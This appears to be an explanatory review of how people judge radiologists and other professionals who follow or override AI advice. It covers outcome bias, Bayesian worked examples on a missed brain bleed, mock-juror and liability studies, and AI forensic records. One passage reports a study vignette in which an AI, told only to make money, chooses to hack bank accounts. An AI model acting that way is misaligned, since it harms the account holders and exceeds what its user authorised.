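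Suppose two radiologists each disagree with an AI about 100 scans. The AI is the better bet on 20 of them, and the radiologist is the better bet on the other 80. The first radiologist follows the AI 20 times, as often as a rational decision maker would, but the AI is the better bet in only ten of those cases. The second follows the AI 40 times, including all 20 cases in which it is the better bet. Each makes the better bet on 80 scans, the same number as if they had ignored the AI. The first radiologist's loss is all discrimination loss, which they can reduce only by learning to tell when the AI is the better bet. The second radiologist's loss is all reliance loss, which they can reduce by following the AI less often.

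The distinction matters because researchers can easily misidentify why people performed poorly. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had followed the AI more often than the benchmark, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Mishra and colleagues found something similar in the used-car experiment, where giving people more information about the AI's advice made them agree with it more often without making them noticeably better at spotting when it was wrong.

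Guo and colleagues also object to treating all wrong choices as equally bad. Choosing the worse adviser hardly matters when the two are almost equally likely to be right, but it matters more as the gap between them grows.

A reliance level is a frequency, so reviewers can't infer it from a single case. After one missed bleed, they can ask whether dismissing that flag was a good bet. To conclude that the radiologist relies on the AI too little, they need a series of cases in which the two disagreed, including those that ended well. They also need to know what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer, which is unknown in the brain scan case because the flag was visible from the start.

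### The brain scan in numbers

Suppose that 2% of the patients scanned at the hospital have a bleed. The AI flags 90% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the scans without a bleed (its specificity). The radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so the bleeds the AI misses are no harder for the radiologist to see than other bleeds, and the clear scans it flags are no harder to read than other clear scans. Over 10,000 scans, these invented figures give the following results.

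| | Patients with a bleed | Patients without a bleed | Chance of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| The AI flags the scan | 180 | 980 | 15.5% |
| The AI flags the scan and the radiologist sees nothing | 9 | 931 | 1.0% |
| The AI and the radiologist both find nothing | 1 | 8,379 | 0.01% |

After a flag, the chance of a bleed is only about 15.5%, because false alarms outnumber real bleeds by more than five to one. Once the radiologist has also looked and seen nothing, it falls to about 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

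2/98 × 0.90/0.10 × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.0097

The first fraction is the odds of a bleed before anyone looks at the scan. The second is how often the AI flags scans with a bleed divided by how often it flags scans without one. The third is the same ratio for how often the radiologist sees nothing.

A decision to dismiss the flag should be judged on the stakes as well as on the chance of being right. The radiologist is about 99% likely to be right to dismiss it, but accuracy alone is a poor guide when bleeds are rare. Somebody who never reported a bleed would be right about 98% of scans, which beats both the AI and the radiologist, and would miss every bleed. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) includes the stakes in its model of a radiologist who uses AI. The radiologist in the model diagnoses the disease when the odds that it is present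 exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

The radiologist in the brain scan case didn't have to choose between following the flag and dismissing it, because a colleague could have read the scan before anyone gave t-PA. A second read costs something every time, but it averts harm only if there is a bleed. It is worth its cost when:

chance of a bleed > cost of the second read ÷ harm averted if there is a bleed

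If the harm of a missed bleed is 50 times the cost of a second read, a second read is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. The chance here was about 1%, so dismissing the flag was defensible. If the harm is 200 times the cost, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and dismissing the flag without a second read was a mistake. The break-even point is a harm about 104 times the cost.

This verdict is the same whether or not the patient was bleeding. In the table, the radiologist dismisses 940 flags, nine of them for patients who are bleeding, and nothing in the example lets the radiologist tell those nine from the other 931. If the harm is 200 times the cost, the radiologist should have asked for a second read in all 940 cases, including the 931 without a bleed. If it is 50 times the cost, all 940 dismissals were defensible, including the nine in which a bleeding patient got t-PA. A hospital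 that disciplines the radiologist for those nine without reviewing the other 931 is mostly punishing bad luck.

The right ratio is harder to determine. A second read takes a colleague's time and may delay treatment for a patient who needs t-PA quickly. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a study in which an AI's false flags lengthened radiologists' reading time by a median of 1 minute 14 seconds. At that rate, the 980 false flags in the table would add about 20 hours before anyone did a second read. The study's researchers thought such delays might outweigh the tool's benefits in busy settings where bleeds are rare. A second read also averts less than the full harm of a missed bleed, because the second reader may miss it too. If second readers would catch only half of these bleeds, a ratio of 200 becomes 100, and dismissing the flag is just about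 defensible.

A hospital can settle the ratio in advance by writing a rule about which dismissed flags need a second read. Otherwise, the reviewers must choose a ratio after learning of the brain damage, and may pick a high one for that reason. Outcome bias could then affect the verdict even though the formula doesn't include the outcome.

An override is also harder to defend when the tool is more accurate, even if the radiologist is just as good. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a comparison of AI services in routine use, cites a product with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 96%. If the hospital had used that product, the chance of a bleed after a dismissed flag would have been about 2.4%, and the radiologist should have asked for a second read even if the harm of a missed bleed was only 50 times the cost of that read.

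How common bleeds are can matter even more. About 40% of the scans in *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) showed bleeding, because the patients had just had a procedure for a stroke. The AI's sensitivity was 95.9% and its specificity 84.6%, while the routine radiology reports had 91.9% and 96.3%. If the errors were independent, a dismissed flag in that group would leave about a 26% chance of a bleed. With the same error rates and bleeds in only 2% of scans, the chance would be about 1%. (How jurors respond to an AI's error rates is a separate question from what the rates imply.)

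### When the outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can still be evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Such evidence is most useful when people have a reason to mislead their evaluators. If all we know about a space shuttle accident is that it happened, it's reasonable to begin by suspecting bad decisions.

The same reasoning applies to carelessness. Suppose that 10% of radiologists are careless and miss 20% of bleeds, while careful radiologists miss 5%. If 1,000 scans with bleeds are divided evenly among all the radiologists, the careless ones read 100 and miss 20, and the careful ones read 900 and miss 45. Careless radiologists therefore account for 20 of the 65 misses, or about 31%. If reviewers know nothing else about a radiologist, one missed bleed raises the chance that the radiologist is careless from 10% to about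 31%. Missing the next bleed too raises it to 64%. Catching a bleed is much weaker evidence, and lowers the chance from 10% only to about 8.6%.

A hospital has good reason to look more closely at a radiologist who has missed a bleed, but it can't conclude much from the miss alone, because more than two-thirds of the misses come from careful radiologists.

Researchers disagree about whether judging by outcomes is a bias at all. In 1992, Hershey and Baron themselves criticised studies of the practice for failing to establish that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. Affirming the consequent means arguing, for example, that because careless radiologists miss bleeds and this radiologist missed one, this radiologist is careless. The probabilistic version isn't always a fallacy. The step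 from 10% to 31% is sound if the starting figures are right, but treating 31% as 100% would be a mistake.

A satisfactory record of how the person worked weakens this inference. Suppose that careful radiologists leave a satisfactory record of their reading 90% of the time, and careless ones 20% of the time. A satisfactory record lowers the chance that the radiologist is careless from 10% to about 2.4%. The miss then raises it to about 9%, compared with 31% without a record. A record can also count against the person. If it is unsatisfactory, the chance is about 47% before the miss and 78% after it.

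These figures assume that a careless radiologist with a good record is still four times as likely to miss a bleed as a careful one. If the record captures everything that makes a reading careful, that difference disappears. Suppose the only thing careless radiologists do wrong is skip some images, and the viewing software's log shows that this radiologist opened them all. Then this radiologist had the same 5% chance of missing the bleed as any careful one, so the miss is not evidence of carelessness. Reviewers may still hold the miss against this person, as people in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment punished workers for bad luck.

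Even when a miss isn't evidence against the radiologist, the hospital can count it when working out how often dismissed flags turn out to be real, and change its rule for second reads if necessary.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation needs error rates that most hospitals probably don't have. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for clots in the lungs at one large American health system as it introduced an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Some radiologists rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the drop came from learning or from automation bias. Only 3.8% of the patients whose first scan went through the AI had another scan within 30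 days, so the hospitals had limited ability to check who was right. That also makes other radiologists' behaviour a poor standard for a review, because a radiologist who rejects half the AI's positive findings could be the best or the worst in the department.

Reviewers who don't know the local rates can repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values. If dismissing the flag was defensible across the whole range, they don't need exact figures. If the verdict changes within the range, they should say the question is open, because otherwise they are likely to judge the decision by its known outcome.

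The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because the AI and the radiologist look at the same images, and a faint bleed may be hard for both to detect. In the example, the radiologist misses ten of the 200 bleeds. If errors are independent, the AI flagged nine of those ten and missed one. If it instead flagged five and missed five, the chance of a bleed after a dismissed flag falls from about 1% to about 0.5%, which makes dismissing the flag easier to defend. That chance rises slightly if the same calcium deposits mislead both. But agreement between the AI and the radiologist becomes less reassuring, because they now miss five of the same bleeds instead of one.

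People tend to ignore this overlap. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. In the model that best fitted the results, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

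Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that a person who counts the same evidence twice can decide worse with an informative AI than without one, although a rational decision maker never does worse with more information. In their model, this happens when the AI is weak and the person already knows much of its information. Reviewers can make the same error if they treat an AI and a radiologist who agree as two independent sources of evidence.

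These findings should also affect how strict reviewers are. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is the best result anyone could achieve, and trained radiologists in a well-run experiment did worse than they would have with ideal reasoning. An error that most competent professionals would have made is weak evidence that the person who made it was negligent.

Radiologists may also know things that neither the AI nor the reviewers do. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did better when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. Suppose the radiologist in the brain scan case remembered the same bright spot from an earlier scan, where it was a false alarm, and thought the AI had flagged it again. If the flag therefore carried no information, the chance of a bleed was about 0.1%, and dismissing it was defensible even if the harm was 200 times the cost. Or suppose a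 nurse had mentioned that the patient was taking blood thinners, and 10% of such patients have a bleed. Then the chance was about 5%, and the radiologist should have asked for a second read even if the harm was only 50 times the cost. If nobody wrote down the old scan or the nurse's remark, the reviewers will use 1% in both cases and be too harsh on the first radiologist and too lenient with the second.

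## How does an AI's advice change who is blamed after harm?

In mock malpractice cases, people blame a doctor more when an AI found what the doctor missed, and about as much as usual when the AI missed it too. In most of these experiments, the patient is harmed in every version of the case. Those experiments show how an AI's advice changes blame after harm, but they don't measure outcome bias, because they can't show whether people would have judged the same decision less harshly if it had ended well.

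### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues ran the mock-juror experiment that Brown University describes and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 people read about the missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer in the chest. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff. AuntMinnie's radiology news report, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, gives the share who sided with the plaintiff.

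| What mock jurors read | Sided with the plaintiff (brain bleed) | Sided with the plaintiff (chest cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "nothing found" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

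In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who blamed the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher when an AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed the bleed, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fell to about a third of participants when they were also told the AI's false omission rate (the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong). The cancer case showed the same pattern, but stating the error rates made less difference.

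Some extra blame for dismissing a flag is reasonable. With the invented error rates used earlier for the brain scan, the chance of a bleed is about 0.1% when a radiologist without an AI sees nothing. If an AI has flagged the scan, the chance is about 1%, and a careful person would do more before dismissing the flag. If the AI also found nothing, the chance is about nine times lower than without an AI, which should count in the radiologist's favor. Mock jurors gave no detectable credit for this until the researchers told them the error rate.

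Jurors became much more lenient when they learned that 50% of the AI's flags were wrong, presumably because they had assumed it was nearly infallible. Bernstein's explanation is that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect." Yet a tool whose flags are right half the time is a good one. If the radiologist from the earlier example dismissed such a flag, the chance of a bleed would still be 5%, enough to justify a second read whenever the harm of a missed bleed is more than 20 times the burden of that read.

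In 2026 the researchers used the same case to test whether the radiologist's workflow affected how many people sided with the plaintiff. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and that the radiologist had found no bleed. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag in view. 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

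With a double read, the radiologist looks at the images twice and forms an opinion before the AI's flag can influence it. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, and the early opinion alone may be enough to produce the result, as the preprint acknowledges. Neither change makes dismissing the flag much safer if the radiologist makes the same mistake both times, so jurors were probably rewarding diligence. That is reasonable, since the legal question is whether the radiologist took enough care. According to a news report in a managed-care journal (AJMC, 2026), nobody knows whether a double read would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

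### Accepting or rejecting a treatment recommendation

Doctors also use AI to choose treatments, and a reasonable choice can turn out badly without the kind of factual mistake involved in missing a bleed. Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI recommendations, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults and found little sign of it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries decide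 for themselves.

The patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her physician accepts or rejects the recommendation. In all four versions the treatment harms Ella, and participants learn this. They then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

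| What the physician did | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's recommendation | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI recommended | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.07 |
| Gave the non-standard dose against the AI's recommendation | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

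The paper gives one of the physicians' means as 60.07 on this 7-point scale, an evident misprint. The reported difference from the 5.79 group implies a mean of about 6.07.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting standard advice looks more reasonable than rejecting it, while accepting and rejecting non-standard advice look about equally reasonable. A simpler description seems to fit their table. A physician who rejects a standard recommendation gives a non-standard dose, so comparing acceptance with rejection mixes the effect of following the AI with the effect of the dose. Among physicians who gave the same dose, American adults rated the decision 0.42 higher when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was. They also rated the standard dose 0.29 higher than the non-standard one, whatever the AI had recommended. When the AI recommends a non-standard dose, following it means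 giving the lower-rated dose, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

The results in Germany were less consistent. Physicians rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had supported it. The AI's support raised their rating of the standard dose by 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. Among German adults, the AI's support made almost no difference to ratings of a non-standard dose.

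These effects are modest. Individual American ratings typically varied by about 1.6 points, so an effect of 0.42 points is roughly a quarter of the usual spread. "About the same" is also imprecise, since the test only ruled out differences of half the usual spread or more. Every average is above the middle of the scale, so people mostly thought the physician's decision was defensible even though Ella was harmed. The mock jurors in the brain bleed case were much harsher, perhaps because they could imagine that the bleed was plainly visible.

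### Where other experiments disagree

In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about doctors who made a mistake with or without a computerised decision aid. Doctors who had agreed with the aid, or followed it against their own opinion, got less blame. Doctors who had defied it got about as much as doctors with no aid. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agreeing with the software barely reduced blame and defying it increased it. Perhaps people now expect more of the software than they did in 2006, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

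In experiments on three American samples, people read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. The judge had either decided alone, followed an algorithm's recommendation, or rejected it. In the first two samples, people blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved, whether the judge had followed it or not. In the third, the differences were too small to tell from chance. So following the algorithm did not reduce blame, and judges were not clearly blamed more for rejecting it than for following it. Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed an algorithm had given up part of the job.

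The difference probably arises because a correct flag on a brain scan shows that there was something to find, while a recommendation of jail doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the crash. People who distrust experts may also think a judge is right to ignore the recommendation. Those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more for rejecting the algorithm than those with the least.

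In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people split responsibility between a human and an AI. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read that a two-member team processing bank loans had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and that nobody knew which member was at fault. They then divided responsibility between the two on a 100-point slider. The human got between 7 and 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was another employee. In one study, for instance, participants gave an employee called Jo 64 points when Jo worked with an AI and 55 when Jo worked with a colleague. The difference also appeared when participants imagined that they themselves were the human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to a belief that an AI has less freedom to act on its own.

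Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people blame an AI heavily when it is free to choose how to reach a goal. In their story, money disappears when an AI hacks into bank accounts. If the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user an average blame score of 87 out of 100 and the AI 47. If the user had only told it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74.

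These two results are consistent if people blame whoever they think chose the harmful act. In an AI-assisted decision, that is usually the human, because the AI only gives advice. But neither result shows how harshly people will judge a radiologist. A slider that splits 100 points can't show whether the human would have received more or less blame working alone. People can also blame an AI heavily without blaming the human any less. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail decisions, found that people blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree, but this doesn't show how much they would blame a judge who follows an AI's advice.

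### Experiments that vary the outcome

Malpractice experiments include harm because, as Tacconelli and colleagues state, nobody can sue without an injury. In a diagnostic case with guaranteed harm, the doctor must have either followed an AI that was wrong or overridden one that was right. Jurors therefore never see the other two combinations, in which the doctor followed correct advice or sensibly dismissed a false alarm.

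When a study includes only bad outcomes, the AI was wrong for the people who followed it and right for those who overrode it. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, asked 212 people to imagine following or rejecting advice on purchases and investments, always with a bad result. Any difference in regret between the two groups could therefore come from the choice itself or from whether the advice was right.

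Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, varied the outcome and used real money. At a German university, 149 people solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's payment. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with the same error rate in the other. A computer picked one of the ten puzzles, and the stranger was paid only if the answer to that puzzle was correct. The stranger could reward or fine the person who had made the choice by up to 40 units (4 euros), and set an amount for each possible result before learning which had happened.

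| Whose answers counted | Average reward after success | Average reward after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers (group with a human delegate) | 20.28 | 7.29 | 12.99 |
| Another participant's | 20.94 | 8.26 | 12.68 |
| Own answers (group with a machine delegate) | 23.78 | 8.53 | 15.25 |
| The machine's | 27.00 | 12.96 | 14.04 |

Feier and colleagues emphasize the results after failures, where people who had delegated to the machine did better than people who had used their own answers (12.96 against 8.53, p = 0.041), while delegating to a human made no real difference. After a success, delegating to the machine brought no significant advantage. The claim that machines deflect blame only when things go wrong is based on these results. But the advantage of delegating to the machine was similar in both cases, 4.4 units after failure and 3.2 after success, and Feier and colleagues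 report no test of whether the two differ.

The last column matters more for outcome bias. Failure lowered the reward by 13 to 15 units in every row, with or without a machine. The machine row is the clearest evidence of this, because participants had already seen how often the algorithm got puzzles wrong, so one failure told them little more about it. They still paid its user 14 units less after an unlucky draw. However, strangers may have set a lower amount for failure because they disliked the thought of missing out on the money, without thinking the decision any worse. Users in this experiment also handed the task over to the machine, so nobody saw its answer and decided whether to accept it.

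In Pezzo's first experiment, 59 undergraduates read about a doctor whose diagnosis was right or wrong, made with or without a decision aid. The aid made people less impressed by a correct diagnosis and less critical of an incorrect one. Using an aid may therefore narrow the gap between how doctors are judged after good and bad outcomes, as though people held them less responsible for either. With 59 people in four groups, this is only weak evidence. The second experiment compared following the aid with defying it, but used only bad outcomes. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) had evaluators judge every combination of AI or human advice and what people then did. The people being judged differed in whether they had behaved selfishly, which is a fair thing to judge someone for, and luck played no part.

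None of these studies varies both whether a person follows or overrides an AI's output and whether the outcome is good or bad. A diagnostic scenario is poorly suited to this, because the radiologist's decision and the patient's actual condition together reveal whether the AI was right, so the outcome can't change while the AI's correctness stays fixed. A treatment with a known risk would work better. An AI could recommend a bypass operation with an 8% death rate, the physician could accept or refuse, and the patient could live or die by chance. Participants would have the odds and the AI's error rates in every version, as in Baron and Hershey's experiments. If overriding an AI makes people punish bad luck more severely, the difference in blame between the two outcomes should be larger for physicians who overrode it. We have good reason to expect outcome bias in reviews of AI-assisted decisions,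 since it appears almost everywhere else, but nobody has measured whether an AI makes it stronger or weaker.

Bad outcomes can also lead people to correct the wrong thing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score only at the end. The score depended mostly on when they sent out aircraft to defend, and the defence adviser's timing was poor. But after a loss, players often kept their defensive approach and delayed their attacks instead. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence and so held aircraft back, which felt protective but did little good. The study was small, and Parakh and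 Feigh inferred blame from what players changed in their own play, but investigators face a similar problem when they work backwards from a single bad result to a chain of decisions.

### How a correct flag becomes "should have known"

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiology lawsuits in the 1990s, on why a missed finding is hard to defend once someone has pointed it out. He explained that when jurors can see an abnormality themselves, they struggle to excuse a trained radiologist who didn't. The defence has always had one good answer, which is that nobody had marked the abnormality when the radiologist read the scan.

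That answer no longer works when an AI correctly flagged the case, because the flag was on the screen before the radiologist decided. Ordinarily, a reviewer affected by hindsight bias has to overestimate what somebody could have foreseen. Here the file contains an accurate, timestamped warning, and the reviewer can easily go straight from "the warning was there" to "the radiologist should have known" without asking how likely the warning was to be right. In the earlier example, a court would see one of the nine dismissed flags that were real and none of the 931 that were false, so the flag would look like knowledge when it had only a 1% chance of being right.

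This explains why error rates had such an effect on mock jurors. Telling jurors the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false, reminds them of the false alarms they don't see. It lowered the figure for the brain bleed from 73% to 49%. Inferring fault from a dismissed flag isn't always wrong, though, because dismissing a flag from a tool that rarely raises false alarms can be a poor decision.

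Doctors may be taken to court for dismissing a correct AI flag, but nothing happens when they sensibly dismiss a false one. Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects doctors to protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, causing patients anxiety, discomfort and unnecessary tests. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule on ultrasound is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to needless treatment. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and accepting the liability if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

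### Crumple zones and liability sinks

M. C. Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to medicine and the law in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They think clinicians are coming to absorb liability the way a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine.

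One example is a system that recommends when a patient with diabetes should start insulin. The clinician can accept the recommendation or replace it, but may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and the recommendation may make them doubt their own assessment. Guidance in England says that a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, so the clinician can be held responsible for following advice that they can't inspect.

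Lawton and colleagues argue that English law pushes more of the blame onto the clinician, who is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to prove that the product was defective, which takes expensive expert evidence about an opaque system. Software supplied without hardware also doesn't seem to count as a product under the relevant consumer law, which dates from 1987. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer is liable for its staff and can afford to pay. A clinician who loses could try to recover some of the money from the developer, but the same obstacles apply and the contract may rule it out.

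Toro-Tobon's objection is more practical. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review an AI's outputs before anybody acts on them, an approach known as "clinician in the loop". Toro-Tobon argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention and can't reliably catch the errors of complex systems. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview and focus group study, physicians accepted that responsibility stays with them but pointed out that they don't control how the tools work. One would have liked developers to share responsibility but thought this unlikely.

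The experiments support these worries only in part. If clinicians were absorbing blame for an AI's mistakes, people should blame them more for following a wrong AI than for making the same mistake alone. Mock jurors didn't, as 50% sided against the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed and 56% did when there was no AI. Pezzo's students and the participants in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment also judged doctors less harshly when the machine had agreed with them. The extra blame in the brain bleed case fell on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI, so it can't have been blame for the AI's error.

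Someone who believes in liability sinks could reply that 50% is still a lot of blame for an error the AI also made, and that the jurors could blame nobody else because the patient had sued only the radiologist. Carro and Lagnado's results give this some support, because participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm when the story included the AI's developer. How much blame a clinician gets may therefore depend on who else could be blamed, and Lawton and colleagues argue that in real claims there are few others.

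Even if the clinician is the easiest person to sue, they may still win, because clinicians are negligent only if their conduct was unreasonable, and following a reliable tool is often reasonable. Lawton and colleagues don't count actual claims, so the liability sink is still a prediction. There is also a case for keeping a named person responsible, which patients in the prostate cancer study wanted. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

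Much of the disagreement is about how much control the clinician has. Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should be liable for decisions where they have "genuine understanding and agency". A radiologist can examine the part of the scan that the AI flagged and form an opinion, so holding them responsible for a careless look seems fair. A doctor who receives an insulin recommendation calculated from data they never see has much less basis for judging it. Two of the remedies in the paper are insurance shared between clinicians and developers, and systems that forecast the results of each treatment instead of recommending one. With forecasts, the doctor would have no single recommendation to override. But if a recorded forecast proves right, a lawyer could still use it against the doctor in court.

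## What record shows what the person knew at the time?

The best evidence of what somebody knew is a record made before anyone learned how the case ended. In the brain scan case, the only such records are the images, the AI's flag and a report of no bleed. Reviewers have to reconstruct the rest while knowing that the patient suffered brain damage. That knowledge can distort the reconstruction in several ways, some of which arise only because an AI was involved.

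### Reading the log backwards

Investigators often start from the harm and work back until they find something that could have gone differently. Here they find the dismissed flag and have little reason to look further. The radiologist saw that flag as one item in a queue, without knowing the outcome.

So the investigators need to find out from the hospital how many flags the radiologist saw that week and how many were false. Suppose the radiologist read 200 head scans and the invented error rates from earlier apply. About four of those patients would have a bleed. The AI would raise about 23 flags, 20 of them false, and the radiologist would dismiss about 19. At that rate, the radiologist would dismiss one real flag every five or six weeks, along with about a hundred false ones.

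The count of false flags depends on hindsight, because it requires knowing the truth about all 200 patients. The radiologist knew only that 19 flags had looked wrong, and probably never learned whether most of them were. The file should therefore show how many flags the radiologist judged to be false at the time, separately from how many later proved to be false.

A fuller log can make hindsight bias worse. Suppose each item in a patient's file has a 5% chance of looking like a sign of a bleed even when there isn't one. A file of ten items then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such sign, and a file of 40 items has an 87% chance. An investigator who knows about the bleed and searches the longer file will usually find what looks like a missed warning, but the same search would find one for most patients who weren't bleeding.

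Wohlstetter's remark about signals being clear after the event comes from a study of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American analysts had plenty of evidence pointing to the attack, but they had much more that pointed to other possibilities. A true warning stands out only once people know that the competing signals were false. Investigators therefore need to collect the competing signals too, such as the week's other flags and the other possible explanations for the patient's symptoms.

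Investigators also need to know when each item reached the radiologist. If the laboratory released a blood result at 2:10 and nobody opened it until 2:40, the radiologist didn't know it at 2:15, although the result's timestamp suggests otherwise.

### Displayed or noticed?

A log can show that the flag was on the screen, but not that the radiologist looked at it, understood it or gave it any weight. A click on "dismiss" is weak evidence of any of these, because a radiologist who dismisses 19 flags a week may click without reading the flag or only after studying the marked area for a minute. The time spent on an image is better evidence, but a long pause could mean careful study or a phone call.

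The log also leaves out whatever didn't pass through the software, such as a nurse's remark about blood thinners. A review based mainly on logs will probably overstate how much the radiologist relied on the AI and understate the role of other information.

Investigators can ask the radiologist, but by then the radiologist knows about the bleed too, and may honestly misremember what they thought that night.

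### Running the AI again

If nobody saved the AI's output, running the scan through the tool again may not reproduce it, because the tool may have changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that investigators of ordinary computer crime can re-examine a preserved disk, whereas an AI provider may silently update or withdraw a model before anyone investigates it. They want a verifiable, timestamped link between each output and the exact version, settings and data that produced it, which they list among the field's unsolved problems.

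Suppose the old version marked the bleed as "possible" and the new one marks it as "highly likely". A reviewer who sees only the new result will think the radiologist ignored a much stronger warning than the one actually shown at the time. An update could also make a clear warning look faint.

Models that generate text can give different answers to the same question even without an update. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that models on shared servers vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and the calculations change with the number of requests the server handles together. The paper recommends reporting how often a re-run matches the original. A model running alone on a local machine, with its random numbers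 fixed, reproduced its answers exactly.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested OpenClaw, an assistant that can act on a user's computer. They fixed everything they could control and still couldn't make it behave identically each time. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a notes file. The software also didn't store the full text the model received when it acted, and that text included memory files that kept changing. An investigator who has the user's question may therefore still lack much of what shaped the answer.

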